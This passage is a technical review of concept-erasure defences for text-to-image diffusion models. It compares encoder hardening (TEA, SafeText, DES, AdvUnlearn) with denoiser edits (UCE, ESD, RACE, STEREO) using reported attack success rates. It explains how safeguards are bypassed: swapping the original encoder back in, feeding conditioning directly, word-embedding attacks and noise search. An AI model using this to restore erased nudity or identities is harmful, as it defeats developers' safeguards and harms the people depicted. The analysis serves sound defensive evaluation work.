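Suppose safe prompts produce the concept 1% of the time, and the best classifier labels 60% of the concept prompts and 52% of the safe ones as concept prompts. Half the divergence is then 8 percentage points, so the concept prompts can produce the concept at most 9% of the time on average.

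The proof uses a classifier that outputs 1 when $h^*(z)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. By the definition of the divergence, the shares of 1s in the two groups differ by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Averaging a group's share over all those thresholds gives the group's average of $h^*$, so $R_c$ and $R_s$ also differ by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$.

The theorem explains why the training has two losses. The discriminator's loss is meant to reduce the divergence, and the loss on anchors keeps $R_s$ low. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. One reason is that it bounds an average over a distribution of prompts, whereas an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A rare string can have a high $h^*$ and still contribute almost nothing to $R_c$.

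Second, the proof requires the family $\mathcal{H}$ to include the threshold classifiers, which depend on how the denoiser responds to the whole conditioning. The discriminator used in training is a two-layer network that processes one token at a time, so it could fail to separate the two groups even when a more complex classifier would succeed. The researchers checked the result with a linear classifier and found that concept prompts and anchors had become harder to separate at every transformer layer of the encoder. This is encouraging, but a more complex classifier might still separate them. The case for TEA therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

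#### Results

*TEA* tested three sets of attack prompts for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average attack success rate was 92.58% for the unedited model, 32.62% for ESD, 1.38% for AdvUnlearn and 1.14% for TEA. The last two are too close to rank on this evidence. TEA preserved performance on ordinary prompts better than AdvUnlearn, with a CLIP score of 30.72 against 29.17. The unedited model scored 31.45 (the paper multiplies CLIP scores by 100).

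The clearest advantage is speed. *TEA* reports that its training takes about five seconds, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD and 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. Training the encoder isn't always fast, since AdvUnlearn also does this and takes about 20 times as long as ESD, which trains the U-Net. TEA is fast because its training uses neither the denoiser nor an adversarial search.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a harder test because it has a transformer denoiser and three text encoders (two CLIP encoders and T5). Hardening all three encoders reduced the average ASR from 42.79% to 7.49%. FID and CLIP score were somewhat worse than with the two other methods tested, but neither of those methods reduced the ASR below 24%.

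The researchers then installed two of these encoders in FLUX.1-dev, a model from another developer, without retraining them. The average ASR fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining successes may be false positives from the detector, NudeNet, which counted bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people as nudity. On the hardest set of prompts, Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet found nudity in 48.10% of images after erasure, while LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that evaluates the whole image, still rated 16.46% of the same images as unsafe.

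TEA also performed well when the attacker had the weights. In a test on a model with ten erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered an identity in 4% of 50 images against TEA, 6% against AdvUnlearn and 92% against ESD. TEA and AdvUnlearn differ by only one image, but both did far better than ESD.

### SafeText and DES

Two methods from 2025 show how little information about the denoiser an encoder defence needs. SafeText trains on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts and uses only the encoder's output. Hu and colleagues minimise

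$$L_u-\lambda L_e,$$

where $L_u$ is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts, and $L_e$ measures how far the embeddings of unsafe prompts have moved. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In effect, safe prompts stay where they were, and unsafe prompts move away from conditioning that used to produce nudity.

Hu and colleagues altered the embeddings of unsafe prompts directly and found that changing their direction worked best. For changes of the same size, rotating the embedding removed 99.3% of the exposed body parts from the generated images, while lengthening it removed only 35.7%. SafeText therefore trains the encoder to place an unsafe prompt's new embedding at right angles to the old one.

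SafeText's main measure is the average share of exposed body parts that disappear from the images, which isn't comparable with an attack success rate (ASR). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed at least 98.4% in each of seven sets of unsafe prompts, three of which came from attacks, while AdvUnlearn removed between 88.8% and 99.7%. SafeText also changed ordinary images much less. Its images for COCO captions differed from the original model's by 0.218 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.512 for AdvUnlearn. SafeText removed at least 90.2% on five other models, including SDXL, after separate training for each.

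Unlike SafeText, DES (Distorting Embedding Space) specifies where an unsafe prompt should end up. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung (2025) set a target for each unsafe prompt by taking the embeddings of thousands of safe prompts, choosing the one least similar to the unsafe prompt, and subtracting the direction that represents "nudity". One loss moves the unsafe prompt towards this target, a second keeps safe prompts in place, and a third makes the word "nudity" equivalent to an empty prompt.

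The training takes 90 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it reduced the average ASR over four sets of attack prompts from 78.04% to 0.52%. On FLUX.1, the average fell from 56.38% to 8.86%. The loss for safe prompts is essential, because training with the first loss alone gave an ASR of 0.35% but an FID of 106.34. Zhang and colleagues saw similar damage when they applied plain ESD to the encoder. In both studies, it was easy to block the concept in the encoder but hard to keep everything else working.

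Even the full version of DES has side effects. FID improved slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44, but the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52. The score fell much more for some innocent prompts. It dropped from 30.34 to 22.06 for "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch", and by more than four points for a prompt about a school bus at a railway crossing.

### Which attacks the encoder has resisted

Many of the very low figures come from lists of attack prompts that other researchers had already published. Those prompts test whether an old attack still works on a new defence. An attacker with the weights can instead search for prompts against the defended model itself. Ahn and Jung report both kinds of test on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

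| Defence | Network it changes | ASR, published prompts (average of four sets) | ASR, new prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 78.04% | 95.78% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 15.40% | 60.56% |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 2.93% | 64.08% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 3.02% | 24.65% |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 37.28% | 77.46% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.44% | 19.72% |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.52% | 18.31% |

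DES stopped nearly all the published prompts, but almost one in five of the new attacks succeeded. The gap was even larger for GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser. A defence tested only on published prompts may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

The two strongest defences in the last column both change the encoder, which supports the case for hardening it. However, they lead SalUn by only about five or six percentage points, and Safe-CLIP, which also changes the encoder, performs worse than all three denoiser edits. The encoder is a good place for a defence, but how the defence is trained matters at least as much as which component it changes.

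These studies also tested only limited kinds of attacker access. Hu and colleagues used only prompts. *TEA* also tests only prompts, assumes attackers can study the weights but not change them, and leaves retraining to future work. Ahn and Jung went beyond prompts with CCE, a word-embedding attack that succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against DES. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the same attack produced nudity in only 35.13% of attempts on the unedited model.

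Ahn and Jung acknowledge that DES mainly addresses attacks through text. When they tested an image-editing model and let the attacker choose both the prompt and the starting image, 26.23% of the results contained nudity. The detector had already flagged 13.11% of the starting images, so some of that nudity probably came from those images.

In every attack through text, the hardened encoder processed the attacker's input before the denoiser received it. The experiments give good evidence that an encoder can resist most prompt attacks, including many by people who have studied its weights, and more limited evidence that it can resist attacks through word embeddings. They don't test conditioning from any source other than the encoder. The theorem in *TEA* has the same scope, because both of its distributions consist of the edited encoder's outputs.

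## Why a hardened encoder leaves the denoiser exposed

Hardening an encoder changes the conditioning the denoiser receives from a typed prompt. The denoiser itself is unchanged, so it responds as before to conditioning from any other source, which anyone who has downloaded the model can supply. This limitation comes from how the two networks are connected, so it applies to AdvUnlearn, TEA, SafeText and DES, however well each trains the encoder.

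The argument has five steps:

1. An image model is a composition, $G\circ\tau$. The prompt $p$ affects the image only through the conditioning $z=\tau(p)$.
2. An encoder defence replaces $\tau$ with $\tau'$ and keeps $G$. The probability $h^*(z)$ that $G$ shows the concept depends only on $G$ and $z$, so it stays the same at every $z$. The bound in *TEA* relies on this, and the paper describes $h^*$ as "a fixed function" on the space of conditionings.
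3. Successful hardening makes $h^*$ low at every conditioning that $\tau'$ produces from a prompt. Very successful hardening also makes it low at every conditioning that $\tau'$ produces from free word embeddings.
4. The denoiser runs on any sequence of vectors with the right dimensions, including sequences that $\tau'$ could never produce.
5. One such sequence is $\tau(c)$, the original encoder's conditioning for the concept's name. There $h^*$ is high, because the original model drew the concept when someone asked for it.

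For every possible $\tau'$, it follows that

$$\sup_{z}\,h^*(z)\;\ge\;h^*(\tau(c)).$$

The left side is the worst case when an attacker chooses the conditioning. Hardening lowers a different quantity, $\max_p h^*(\tau'(p))$, the worst case when an attacker chooses the prompt.

Better training of the encoder can't fix this. *TEA* proves in an appendix that its training has an ideal end point, at which concept prompts and safe anchors produce identical distributions of conditioning, so no classifier can separate them. Even an encoder that reached this point would leave the denoiser unchanged.

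Hardening may also change the empty-prompt conditioning that guidance uses, which step 2 leaves out. This change can slightly affect how $G$ behaves, but someone who supplies both conditionings removes the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose the erased concept is nudity, and consider four possible conditionings. The probabilities are invented.

| Conditioning | Where it comes from | $h^*$ |
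|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | Either encoder, given "a woman in a garden" | 0.02 |
| $z_2$ | The hardened encoder, given the most effective adversarial prompt | 0.05 |
| $z_3$ | The hardened encoder, given the most effective free word embedding | 0.40 |
| $z_4$ | The original encoder, given "a nude woman in a garden" | 0.95 |

Before the hardening, the plain request produced nudity in 95% of images. Afterwards, even the best prompt produces it in only 5%, so a test with prompts would correctly record a large improvement. But someone who can pass embeddings directly to the denoiser can use $z_4$ and still get nudity in 95% of images.

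Suppose the developer trains the encoder for longer, until even the best word embedding leads only to $z_2$. The success rate of a word-embedding attack falls from 40% to 5%, but the conditioning attack stays at 95% because the hardened encoder doesn't produce $z_4$.

These probabilities are for a single image, and an attacker can try again with new starting noise. At 5%, the first success takes 20 images on average, and the chance of at least one success in 20 images is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. At 95%, one image is usually enough. A hosted service can limit attempts, but nobody can do so on a home computer. The same low success rate under prompt attacks therefore gives less protection in an open release than on a hosted service.

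### Putting the original encoder back

The attacker in this example can get $z_4$ without a search by running the original encoder on the plain request. Pairing that encoder with the unchanged denoiser gives $G\circ\tau$, the model from before the defence. It produces the same images from the same starting noise, apart from rounding errors. The attacker doesn't need example images, optimisation or knowledge of how the developer hardened the encoder.

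This is a deduction from the model's design, but published results already contain the relevant comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser with both encoders, and the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded in 21.13% of attempts with the hardened encoder and 100% with the original. Restoring the original encoder therefore removes the defence, and it also reverses the hardened encoder's losses in FID and CLIP score.

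The results in *TEA* allow the same comparison for ordinary prompts. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, NudeNet detected 8 exposed body parts with the hardened encoder. This was a reduction of more than 99%, so NudeNet must have detected over 800 with the original encoder and the same denoiser.

Swapping back the original encoder can also undo several erasures at once. TEA trained one encoder to erase ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, after which a face classifier recognised the erased people in less than 1% of images. Recognition of 100 other celebrities also fell, from 89.8% in the original model to 82.6%. Restoring the original encoder would bring back all ten people and reverse the drop in recognition for the other 100.

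Developers can reuse a hardened encoder because text encoders are easy to replace, but this helps an attacker even more. AdvUnlearn's encoder protected the customised model DreamShaper only weakly, probably because it hadn't been trained for that denoiser. An attacker who restores DreamShaper's original encoder doesn't have this problem, because that encoder already fits the denoiser.

Replacing the hardened encoder with the original requires a copy of the original. The whole unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 model is public, so an attacker doesn't need to remove a defence from it, and researchers use it mainly as a test case. The swap matters more for a new model whose developer releases the denoiser only with a hardened encoder. If the developer started from a public encoder, an attacker can still rebuild the unprotected model by swapping that encoder back in.

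Neither paper's formal threat model includes an attacker who can swap the encoder. Zhang and colleagues define an attack as a change to a few tokens or a continuous perturbation of the word embeddings, and the limitations they list concern computing time. The attackers in *TEA* work only through prompts. An encoder swap therefore doesn't contradict either paper's results on prompts, but it shows that those results don't extend to an attacker who can choose which encoder to run.

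### Models with more than one encoder

Newer models often combine several encoders, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 does. According to *TEA*, FLUX.1-dev uses one CLIP encoder and T5-XXL, a large language model. CLIP produces a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 produces a vector for each token.

The argument applies to FLUX.1-dev with little change. Its conditioning is a pair, $z=(z_{\text{CLIP}},z_{\text{T5}})$, and $h^*$ depends on both parts. Hardening both encoders changes which pairs a prompt can produce but doesn't change the value of $h^*$ at any pair, so someone who restores both encoders restores the original model.

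Text encoders are easy to swap. FLUX.1-dev worked with the encoders that the TEA researchers had hardened for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so an attacker could probably replace hardened encoders with the originals from any other release that includes them.

When an image model uses several text encoders, the developer has more to protect. If the developer hardened only CLIP, T5 could still pass a request for nudity to the denoiser. TEA's training therefore uses a separate discriminator for each of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

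A word-embedding attack may have more influence over a model that uses T5 than over one that uses CLIP. In T5, every position can draw on every other, so a single free vector can change the whole sequence, whereas in CLIP it affects only its own position and those after it.

The same reasoning applies to a model that uses another language model as its encoder. If the original language model is public, an attacker can restore it. If the image developer trained the encoder further and released only a hardened version, the attacker has to find suitable conditioning another way.

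### Attacks that still pass through the hardened encoder

Word-embedding attacks give some evidence of what an attacker can do that prompts alone can't. The hardened encoder still processes the vector the attacker chooses, so these attacks understate what an attacker can do with full control of the conditioning the denoiser receives.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with CCE, the attack by Pham and colleagues that learns a new word from example images. It did better than the prompt attack on all six concepts:

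| Erased concept | ASR, prompt attack (UnlearnDiffAtk) | ASR, word-embedding attack (CCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Two other prompt attacks, PEZ and PH2P, never exceeded 6% on any of these concepts. AdvUnlearn looked much stronger against prompt attacks for objects and styles than for nudity, but that advantage mostly disappears under CCE, which brought back parachutes and garbage trucks more often than nudity. An encoder can therefore block almost every prompt researchers try and still produce harmful conditioning from inputs that can't be typed.

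Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the larger search space of continuous vectors. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because AdvUnlearn also trains against continuous vectors. The position of the vector may matter too. AdvUnlearn's training places it in front of the concept's name, while CCE learns a new word to stand for the concept.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how closely an attack resembles the training. They compared three ways of using the free vector during training. The ASR was 21.13% when they placed the vector in front of the name, 36.63% when they replaced the name with it, and 45.07% when they added it to the name's embedding. Part of the first method's advantage could come from matching the test attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, which also puts its tokens at the front. Similarly, P4D had an ASR of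 19.72% against AdvUnlearn, slightly lower than UnlearnDiffAtk's. Zhang and colleagues expected this because AdvUnlearn trains against the same attack loss that P4D uses.

#### Three figures for the same attack

Other researchers report much higher rates for CCE against AdvUnlearn. Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026), in *BARRIER*, a paper on a different erasure method, give 66.31% for nudity. The figure in *TINA* is 76.76%. All three papers used versions of AdvUnlearn's encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and all three also tested UnlearnDiffAtk:

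| Source | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | Successes that would give the CCE figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 21.13% | 39.44% | 56 of 142 |
| Miksa and colleagues | 3.40% | 66.31% | 63 of 95 |
| *TINA* | 23.24% | 76.76% | 109 of 142 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages. Based on these counts, Zhang and colleagues and the TINA researchers appear to have used test sets of the same size. Both groups took their prompts from I2P. Miksa and colleagues followed the setup of STEREO, a defence that trains the denoiser against attacks, and seem to have used a smaller set.

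Between Zhang and colleagues' paper and *TINA*, CCE's rate nearly doubled, while the prompt attack's rose by only two percentage points. A more sensitive nudity detector could raise CCE's rate, but it should also raise the prompt attack's. In *BARRIER*, the prompt attack did much worse than in the other two papers, and CCE still did well. The pattern is the same for Van Gogh's style, where Zhang and colleagues and *TINA* both report 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, but CCE rose from 28% in the first paper to 44% in the second.

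The most likely explanation is that the groups ran CCE differently. The attack learns its vector from example images, so its strength depends on which images the researchers choose and how they run the search. Its strength also varies widely on models with no defence. Miksa and colleagues report 94.73% for CCE on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Ahn and Jung, who developed DES, found 35.13% on the very similar version 1.5.

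Chance may also explain part of the difference between 56 and 109 successes. If the 142 images in each test were independent attempts, luck could not plausibly explain a difference that large. But CCE can reuse one learned vector across many prompts, and when it does, a single good or bad vector shifts the whole result. Repeating the attack with several vectors would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of vector.

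The higher figures are the better guide to the risk, because an attacker will use the best version of an attack, and results from a weak version are poor evidence of what a stronger one could do. The researchers' incentives are another reason to trust the higher figures. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own defence, and Miksa and colleagues were testing a competitor to theirs. In *TINA*, however, CCE is a baseline for the paper's own attack to beat, so the researchers had little reason to exaggerate CCE's success.

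*TINA* also shows how much the choice of attack can change a ranking. Among eight defences against nudity, AdvUnlearn had the second-lowest ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk and the highest under CCE. The same was true for Van Gogh's style. In *BARRIER*, two denoiser edits did worse than AdvUnlearn under CCE, and a third did equally badly. Still, both papers show that robustness to prompts is a poor predictor of robustness to word embeddings.

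A hardened encoder may leave the denoiser exposed because the denoiser is unchanged. It responds to harmful conditioning exactly as it did before, so an encoder-only defence has to stop every harmful conditioning from reaching it. Editing the denoiser can at least weaken that response.

There is little evidence on other encoder defences. Ahn and Jung tested DES with a version of CCE that did poorly even on the unedited model, and the tests of TEA and SafeText don't include word-embedding attacks. One of these methods may therefore resist CCE much better than AdvUnlearn does, but showing this would require a version of the attack that works well on an unprotected model.

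### Hosted services and the cost of an attack

A company that runs its model on its own servers and accepts only text can reasonably argue that customers never get to choose the conditioning. Hardening helps in this case because it lowers $\max_p h^*(\tau'(p))$, and the results of prompt attacks are the right evidence. The argument would be weaker if the service let customers upload learned word embeddings, because the rates of 39% to 77% under CCE would then be relevant.

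A developer who releases the weights could argue that the defence still makes misuse harder. Many people run a model as they receive it, and a hardened encoder will stop most of them from producing the concept by accident or with a simple request. This protection is useful, especially when the training takes only seconds.

A determined user needs little extra effort to get around this, however, because anyone with a copy of the original encoder can swap it back in and undo hours of hardening without any training. Only one person has to do this, because they can share the reassembled model with people who lack the skill. Users who have no interest in the erased concept may also want the original encoder, since it gives better images and follows prompts more closely. The side effects of hardening can therefore reduce how long the defence lasts.

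### Could a developer tie the denoiser to its encoder?

If swapping encoders is the easiest attack, a developer might try to build a denoiser that works only with the hardened encoder. The several ways to do this fail for different reasons.

The simplest way to restrict the denoiser to the hardened encoder would be a software check that blocks any other encoder. On a server, this adds no protection, because the provider already controls which encoder runs. On a user's own computer, the user can remove the check, just as they can remove a safety filter.

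Another approach would be to change the format in which the two networks communicate. Suppose the developer multiplies each vector that leaves the hardened encoder by an invertible matrix $R$, and replaces the denoiser's matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ with $W_KR^{-1}$ and $W_VR^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the official pair works as before:

$$(W_KR^{-1})(Rz)=W_Kz.$$

The original encoder doesn't apply $R$, so its output no longer makes sense to the denoiser, and a plain swap fails. But the concept is still there. The probability of showing it is now $\tilde h(z)=h^*(R^{-1}z)$, and because $R$ is invertible,

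$$\sup_z\tilde h(z)=\sup_z h^*(z).$$

Every harmful conditioning still exists in the new format. An open release would also reveal the format, because the hardened encoder contains it. The developer trained the new encoder to preserve the descriptions of harmless prompts, so the two encoders should describe those prompts similarly, and comparing their descriptions would reveal how the formats correspond. A more complicated transformation might take longer to work out, but it would have the same weakness. It would also stop other developers from using the hardened encoder as a plug-in, and plug-in use is one of the main arguments for this type of defence.

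A developer could instead train a new encoder together with the denoiser and never publish the unhardened version. This would be a more serious obstacle because an attacker could not download it. *TEA* names resistance to fine-tuning as an important direction for future work on its encoder, and such resistance would be useful here. It would achieve little with a public encoder such as CLIP, because an attacker who has the original has no reason to fine-tune the hardened copy.

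Keeping the original encoder private would still leave the denoiser's other inputs open. An attacker could search for a conditioning embedding directly or control the starting noise. The attack in *TINA* keeps the prompt empty and searches for the starting noise. It produced nudity in 78.87% of attempts against AdvUnlearn. The search begins with an image that already shows the concept, so we can't tell from the success rate alone how much the denoiser contributed. But AdvUnlearn's denoiser can still generate nudity, because its parameters are the same as in the original model.

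The remaining option is to train the denoiser to generate something harmless whenever it receives conditioning that the hardened encoder would not produce. This would actually tie the two networks together, because the original encoder's $\tau(c)$ would no longer lead to the concept. But it would work by lowering $h^*$, so the protection would come from editing the denoiser.

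## Erasing the concept inside the denoiser

A conditioning attack gets past a hardened encoder because the denoiser behind it still has its original $h^*$. Some defenders therefore edit the denoiser. Suppose the edit turns $G$ into $G'$, and let $h'(z)$ be the probability that $G'$ shows the concept when given the conditioning $z$. The aim is to make

$$\sup_z\,h'(z)$$

small. This number limits every attack that leaves the weights alone and starts from ordinary random noise, whether the attacker types a prompt, learns a word embedding or supplies the conditioning directly.

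Swapping encoders doesn't help an attacker when the concept has been erased inside the denoiser. ESD trains the denoiser with the original CLIP encoder, and its loss acts at $\tau(c)$, the conditioning that gets past every hardened encoder. The attacker has to find another conditioning at which $h'$ is still high. How hard that is depends on which layers the edit changes and which inputs it trains against.

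### Edits limited to cross-attention

We can work out exactly what UCE does, because it recalculates the cross-attention matrices in one step. Let $c$ be the conditioning vector for the concept's name, $a$ the vector for a harmless substitute, and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ the vectors for descriptions that should keep their meaning. In the general form that Kim and Qi give for such methods, the new matrix $W'$ minimises

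$$\|W'c-Wa\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|W'r_i-Wr_i\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'=WM,\qquad M=\Big(ac^{\top}+\sum_i r_ir_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(cc^{\top}+\sum_i r_ir_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the descriptions but not on the layer, so the keys and values in every cross-attention layer change by the same factor. The edited denoiser treats $z$ as the original treated $Mz$, where $M$ multiplies each of the 77 vectors. In other words, $h'(z)=h^*(Mz)$, provided the empty-prompt conditioning goes through the same change. Except by coincidence $M$ is invertible, and then

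$$\sup_z\,h'(z)=\sup_z\,h^*(z).$$

UCE therefore lowers the probability for prompts that name the concept but doesn't change the worst case. The algebra is the same as for a format change that a developer might use to tie a denoiser to its encoder. Changing the denoiser's weights doesn't by itself lower the maximum of $h^*$.

ESD-x also changes only cross-attention, but it trains each layer separately. No single matrix describes the changes to all the layers, and a conditioning that restores the keys in one layer may not restore them in the next. The exact argument therefore doesn't apply to ESD-x, and its robustness has to be tested experimentally.

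### Comparing edits by depth

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept when someone prompts for it, but the model may still be able to generate it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely however someone asks for them. By the algebra above, UCE is purely guidance-based avoidance.

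To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tried to bring each concept back with textual inversion, a word-embedding attack, and UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt attack. They used a classifier to check whether each image showed the concept, and also measured how well each edited model could still draw unrelated concepts.

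Three of the methods are new here. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit, each time targeting embeddings that still produce the concept after the previous edit. Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the concept less likely. Task Vector trains a copy of the U-Net to generate the concept more readily, then shifts the original weights in the direction opposite to the change that training produced.

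| Method | Part of the denoiser it edits | Plain name | Word-embedding attack | Prompt attack | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | Wider U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | U-Net, trained against attacks | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
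| Task Vector | U-Net | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | U-Net | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

All the figures are classification accuracies. A defender wants the last column to be high and the three before it to be low.

Every method looks successful when the prompt uses the concept's plain name. But the word-embedding attack, using one freely chosen vector, undid most of UCE's edit. The classifier recognised the concept in 71.2% of UCE's images under this attack, compared with 78.0% of the unedited model's images.

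Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u is the fairest test of how much of the U-Net to train, because both use the same loss and differ only in the layers they train. Training more of the U-Net, as ESD-u does, cut the success rate of the word-embedding attack from 65.9% to 31.8%, and accuracy on unrelated concepts fell by less than one percentage point. For these concepts at least, the added protection outweighed the small loss in accuracy, although almost a third of the images were still recognisable.

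STEREO and gradient ascent reduced the attack's success rate further, to 6.3% and 0.6%, but accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to 52.8% and 52.2%, more than 22 points below UCE. Task Vector matched STEREO under the word-embedding attack and kept accuracy at 60.4%, although it did worse against prompts. The table includes only one setting of each method, so it doesn't show the best balance any method can reach between resistance and accuracy. A weaker version of gradient ascent, for example, might preserve more accuracy but resist the attack less.

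The prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded more often than the word-embedding attack, textual inversion, against both gradient ascent (6.5% to 0.6%) and Task Vector (10.3% to 6.2%), even though free vectors can take many more values than tokens can. This is probably because textual inversion learns a single vector, while UnlearnDiffAtk changes several tokens. Gradient ascent's 0.6% therefore can't be the highest success rate available to someone who controls word embeddings.

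### RACE searches the conditioning, but only near the concept's name

RACE, the method that *R.A.C.E* introduces, adds an attack to ESD's training. At each step, the model under training partly denoises a latent with the concept's name as the prompt. The search then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the conditioning that brings the concept back, and training minimises

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(c)+\delta)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2,$$

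where $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the prediction that ESD would have taught the model for the plain name. Most earlier searches had to consider many denoising steps, but this one uses a single step, which makes it cheap enough to repeat thousands of times.

In RACE's formulas, $\delta$ enters after the text encoder, so RACE searches over conditioning. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) instead calls it "single-step textual inversion", which would place the search at the encoder's input. The distinction matters because RACE's search can reach vectors that no word embedding produces.

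The RACE paper also provides some of the few published figures for attacks on conditioning. It reports how often searches of different strengths recovered each concept, apparently from the ESD models that RACE starts from. At the chosen strength, the search recovered nudity in 96% of attempts, Van Gogh's style in 88% and golf balls in 82%, compared with 80%, 36% and 16% for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacks differ in more than their inputs. Still, a denoiser that resists most prompts for golf balls can be highly vulnerable to small changes in the conditioning.

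Training against the search made prompt attacks harder. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 80% to 47% for nudity, from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh and from 68% to 38% for churches. But it fell only from 79% to 68% for violence and from 85% to 80% for illegal acts. The paper suggests that the words "violence" and "illegal act" match the harmful images poorly, which makes them poor starting points for the search.

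This weakness comes from the limit on $\delta$. Each number in the conditioning can change only slightly, so the training covers a small box around one point. A synonym may lie outside that box. When the researchers also erased "nude", "nsfw" and "bare", P4D's success rate fell from 49% to 42%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's fell only from 47% to 46%.

The main tests of RACE use only prompts. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) later tested it with CCE, Pham and colleagues' word-embedding attack, and recovered nudity in 71.13% of attempts. A search over word embeddings reaches fewer conditionings than a free search would, but it isn't confined to a box around the word "nudity". A defence that searches the larger space can therefore still fail against an attack on the smaller one if it covers only a small region.

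Yin and colleagues offer a second explanation. The quality of an adversarial input depends on an average over many denoising steps and noise samples, but RACE estimates it from one random draw. They compared searches that used 100 draws, 10 draws and one draw on partly erased models, scoring how closely the resulting images matched the concept. The average scores were 26.22, 24.97 and 23.79, respectively. A search with one draw trains the defence on weaker attacks, so it may miss inputs that an attacker using a more thorough search would find.

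### STEREO's two stages

STEREO is built around the attack that defeats RACE. Srivatsan and colleagues argue that earlier methods ask one training process to do two conflicting jobs, since the model has to resist a growing collection of attacks while still drawing everything else well. They separate the search from the final edit:

1. A first edit erases the concept from a copy of the original model.
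2. A word-embedding attack on this copy learns a new "word" that brings the concept back, and STEREO saves the word.
3. Another edit erases the new word, and the attack runs again. The rounds continue until there is a varied list of words, each of which defeated some version of the model.
4. STEREO returns to the original model, so the damage from repeated edits doesn't carry over.
5. One final round of training erases the concept together with the whole list, while an anchor concept helps to preserve ordinary images.

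The first three steps form the Search Thoroughly Enough stage, and the last two form Robustly Erase Once. Repeating the attack matters because a single attack finds only one way to recover the concept. After an edit blocks that way, the next attack has to find another.

The final stage relies on a way of combining several prompts in one noise prediction. Let $a$ be the anchor and $w_1,\dots,w_k$ the prompts containing the saved words. Leaving out the latent and the step number, the combination has the form

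$$\epsilon(\varnothing)+\eta_a\big[\epsilon(a)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\big[\epsilon(w_i)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big].$$

With one prompt and no anchor, this is ESD's training target. The additional prompts push the prediction away from every saved word at once, and the anchor, which ESD lacks, pulls it towards something harmless for the model to draw instead.

The stated goal of STEREO is broader than its search. Srivatsan and colleagues want the erased model to resist malicious inputs from the "text embedding space", which they define as the space of the text encoder's outputs. But their attack learns a vector at the encoder's input, so every example in the training list has passed through CLIP. Because STEREO changes the denoiser, it may also protect against conditioning that CLIP can't produce, but neither the search nor the CCE test checks this.

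### Defences resist the attacks they train against

Yin and colleagues' nudity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 include two defences that change the encoder, one of them their own S-GRACE, and two that change the denoiser.

| Defence | Network it changes | What its training search varies | Prompt attack (UnlearnDiffAtk) | Word-embedding attack (CCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Word embeddings in front of the concept's name | 21.13% | 57.75% |
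| S-GRACE | Text encoder | Word embeddings in front of the concept's name | 12.68% | 59.86% |
| RACE | Denoiser | Conditioning near the concept's name | 47.00% | 71.13% |
| STEREO | Denoiser | Word embeddings learned by repeated attacks | 30.99% | 5.63% |

RACE did worse than both encoder defences under both attacks, so changing the denoiser is not enough. Changing it may still be necessary against an attacker who skips the encoder, but the change has to cover the inputs the attacker will try.

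STEREO trains with CCE and resists that attack best. UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt attack, succeeded against it in 30.99% of attempts, more than five times CCE's rate. AdvUnlearn, whose training resembles UnlearnDiffAtk, resists that attack better than it resists CCE.

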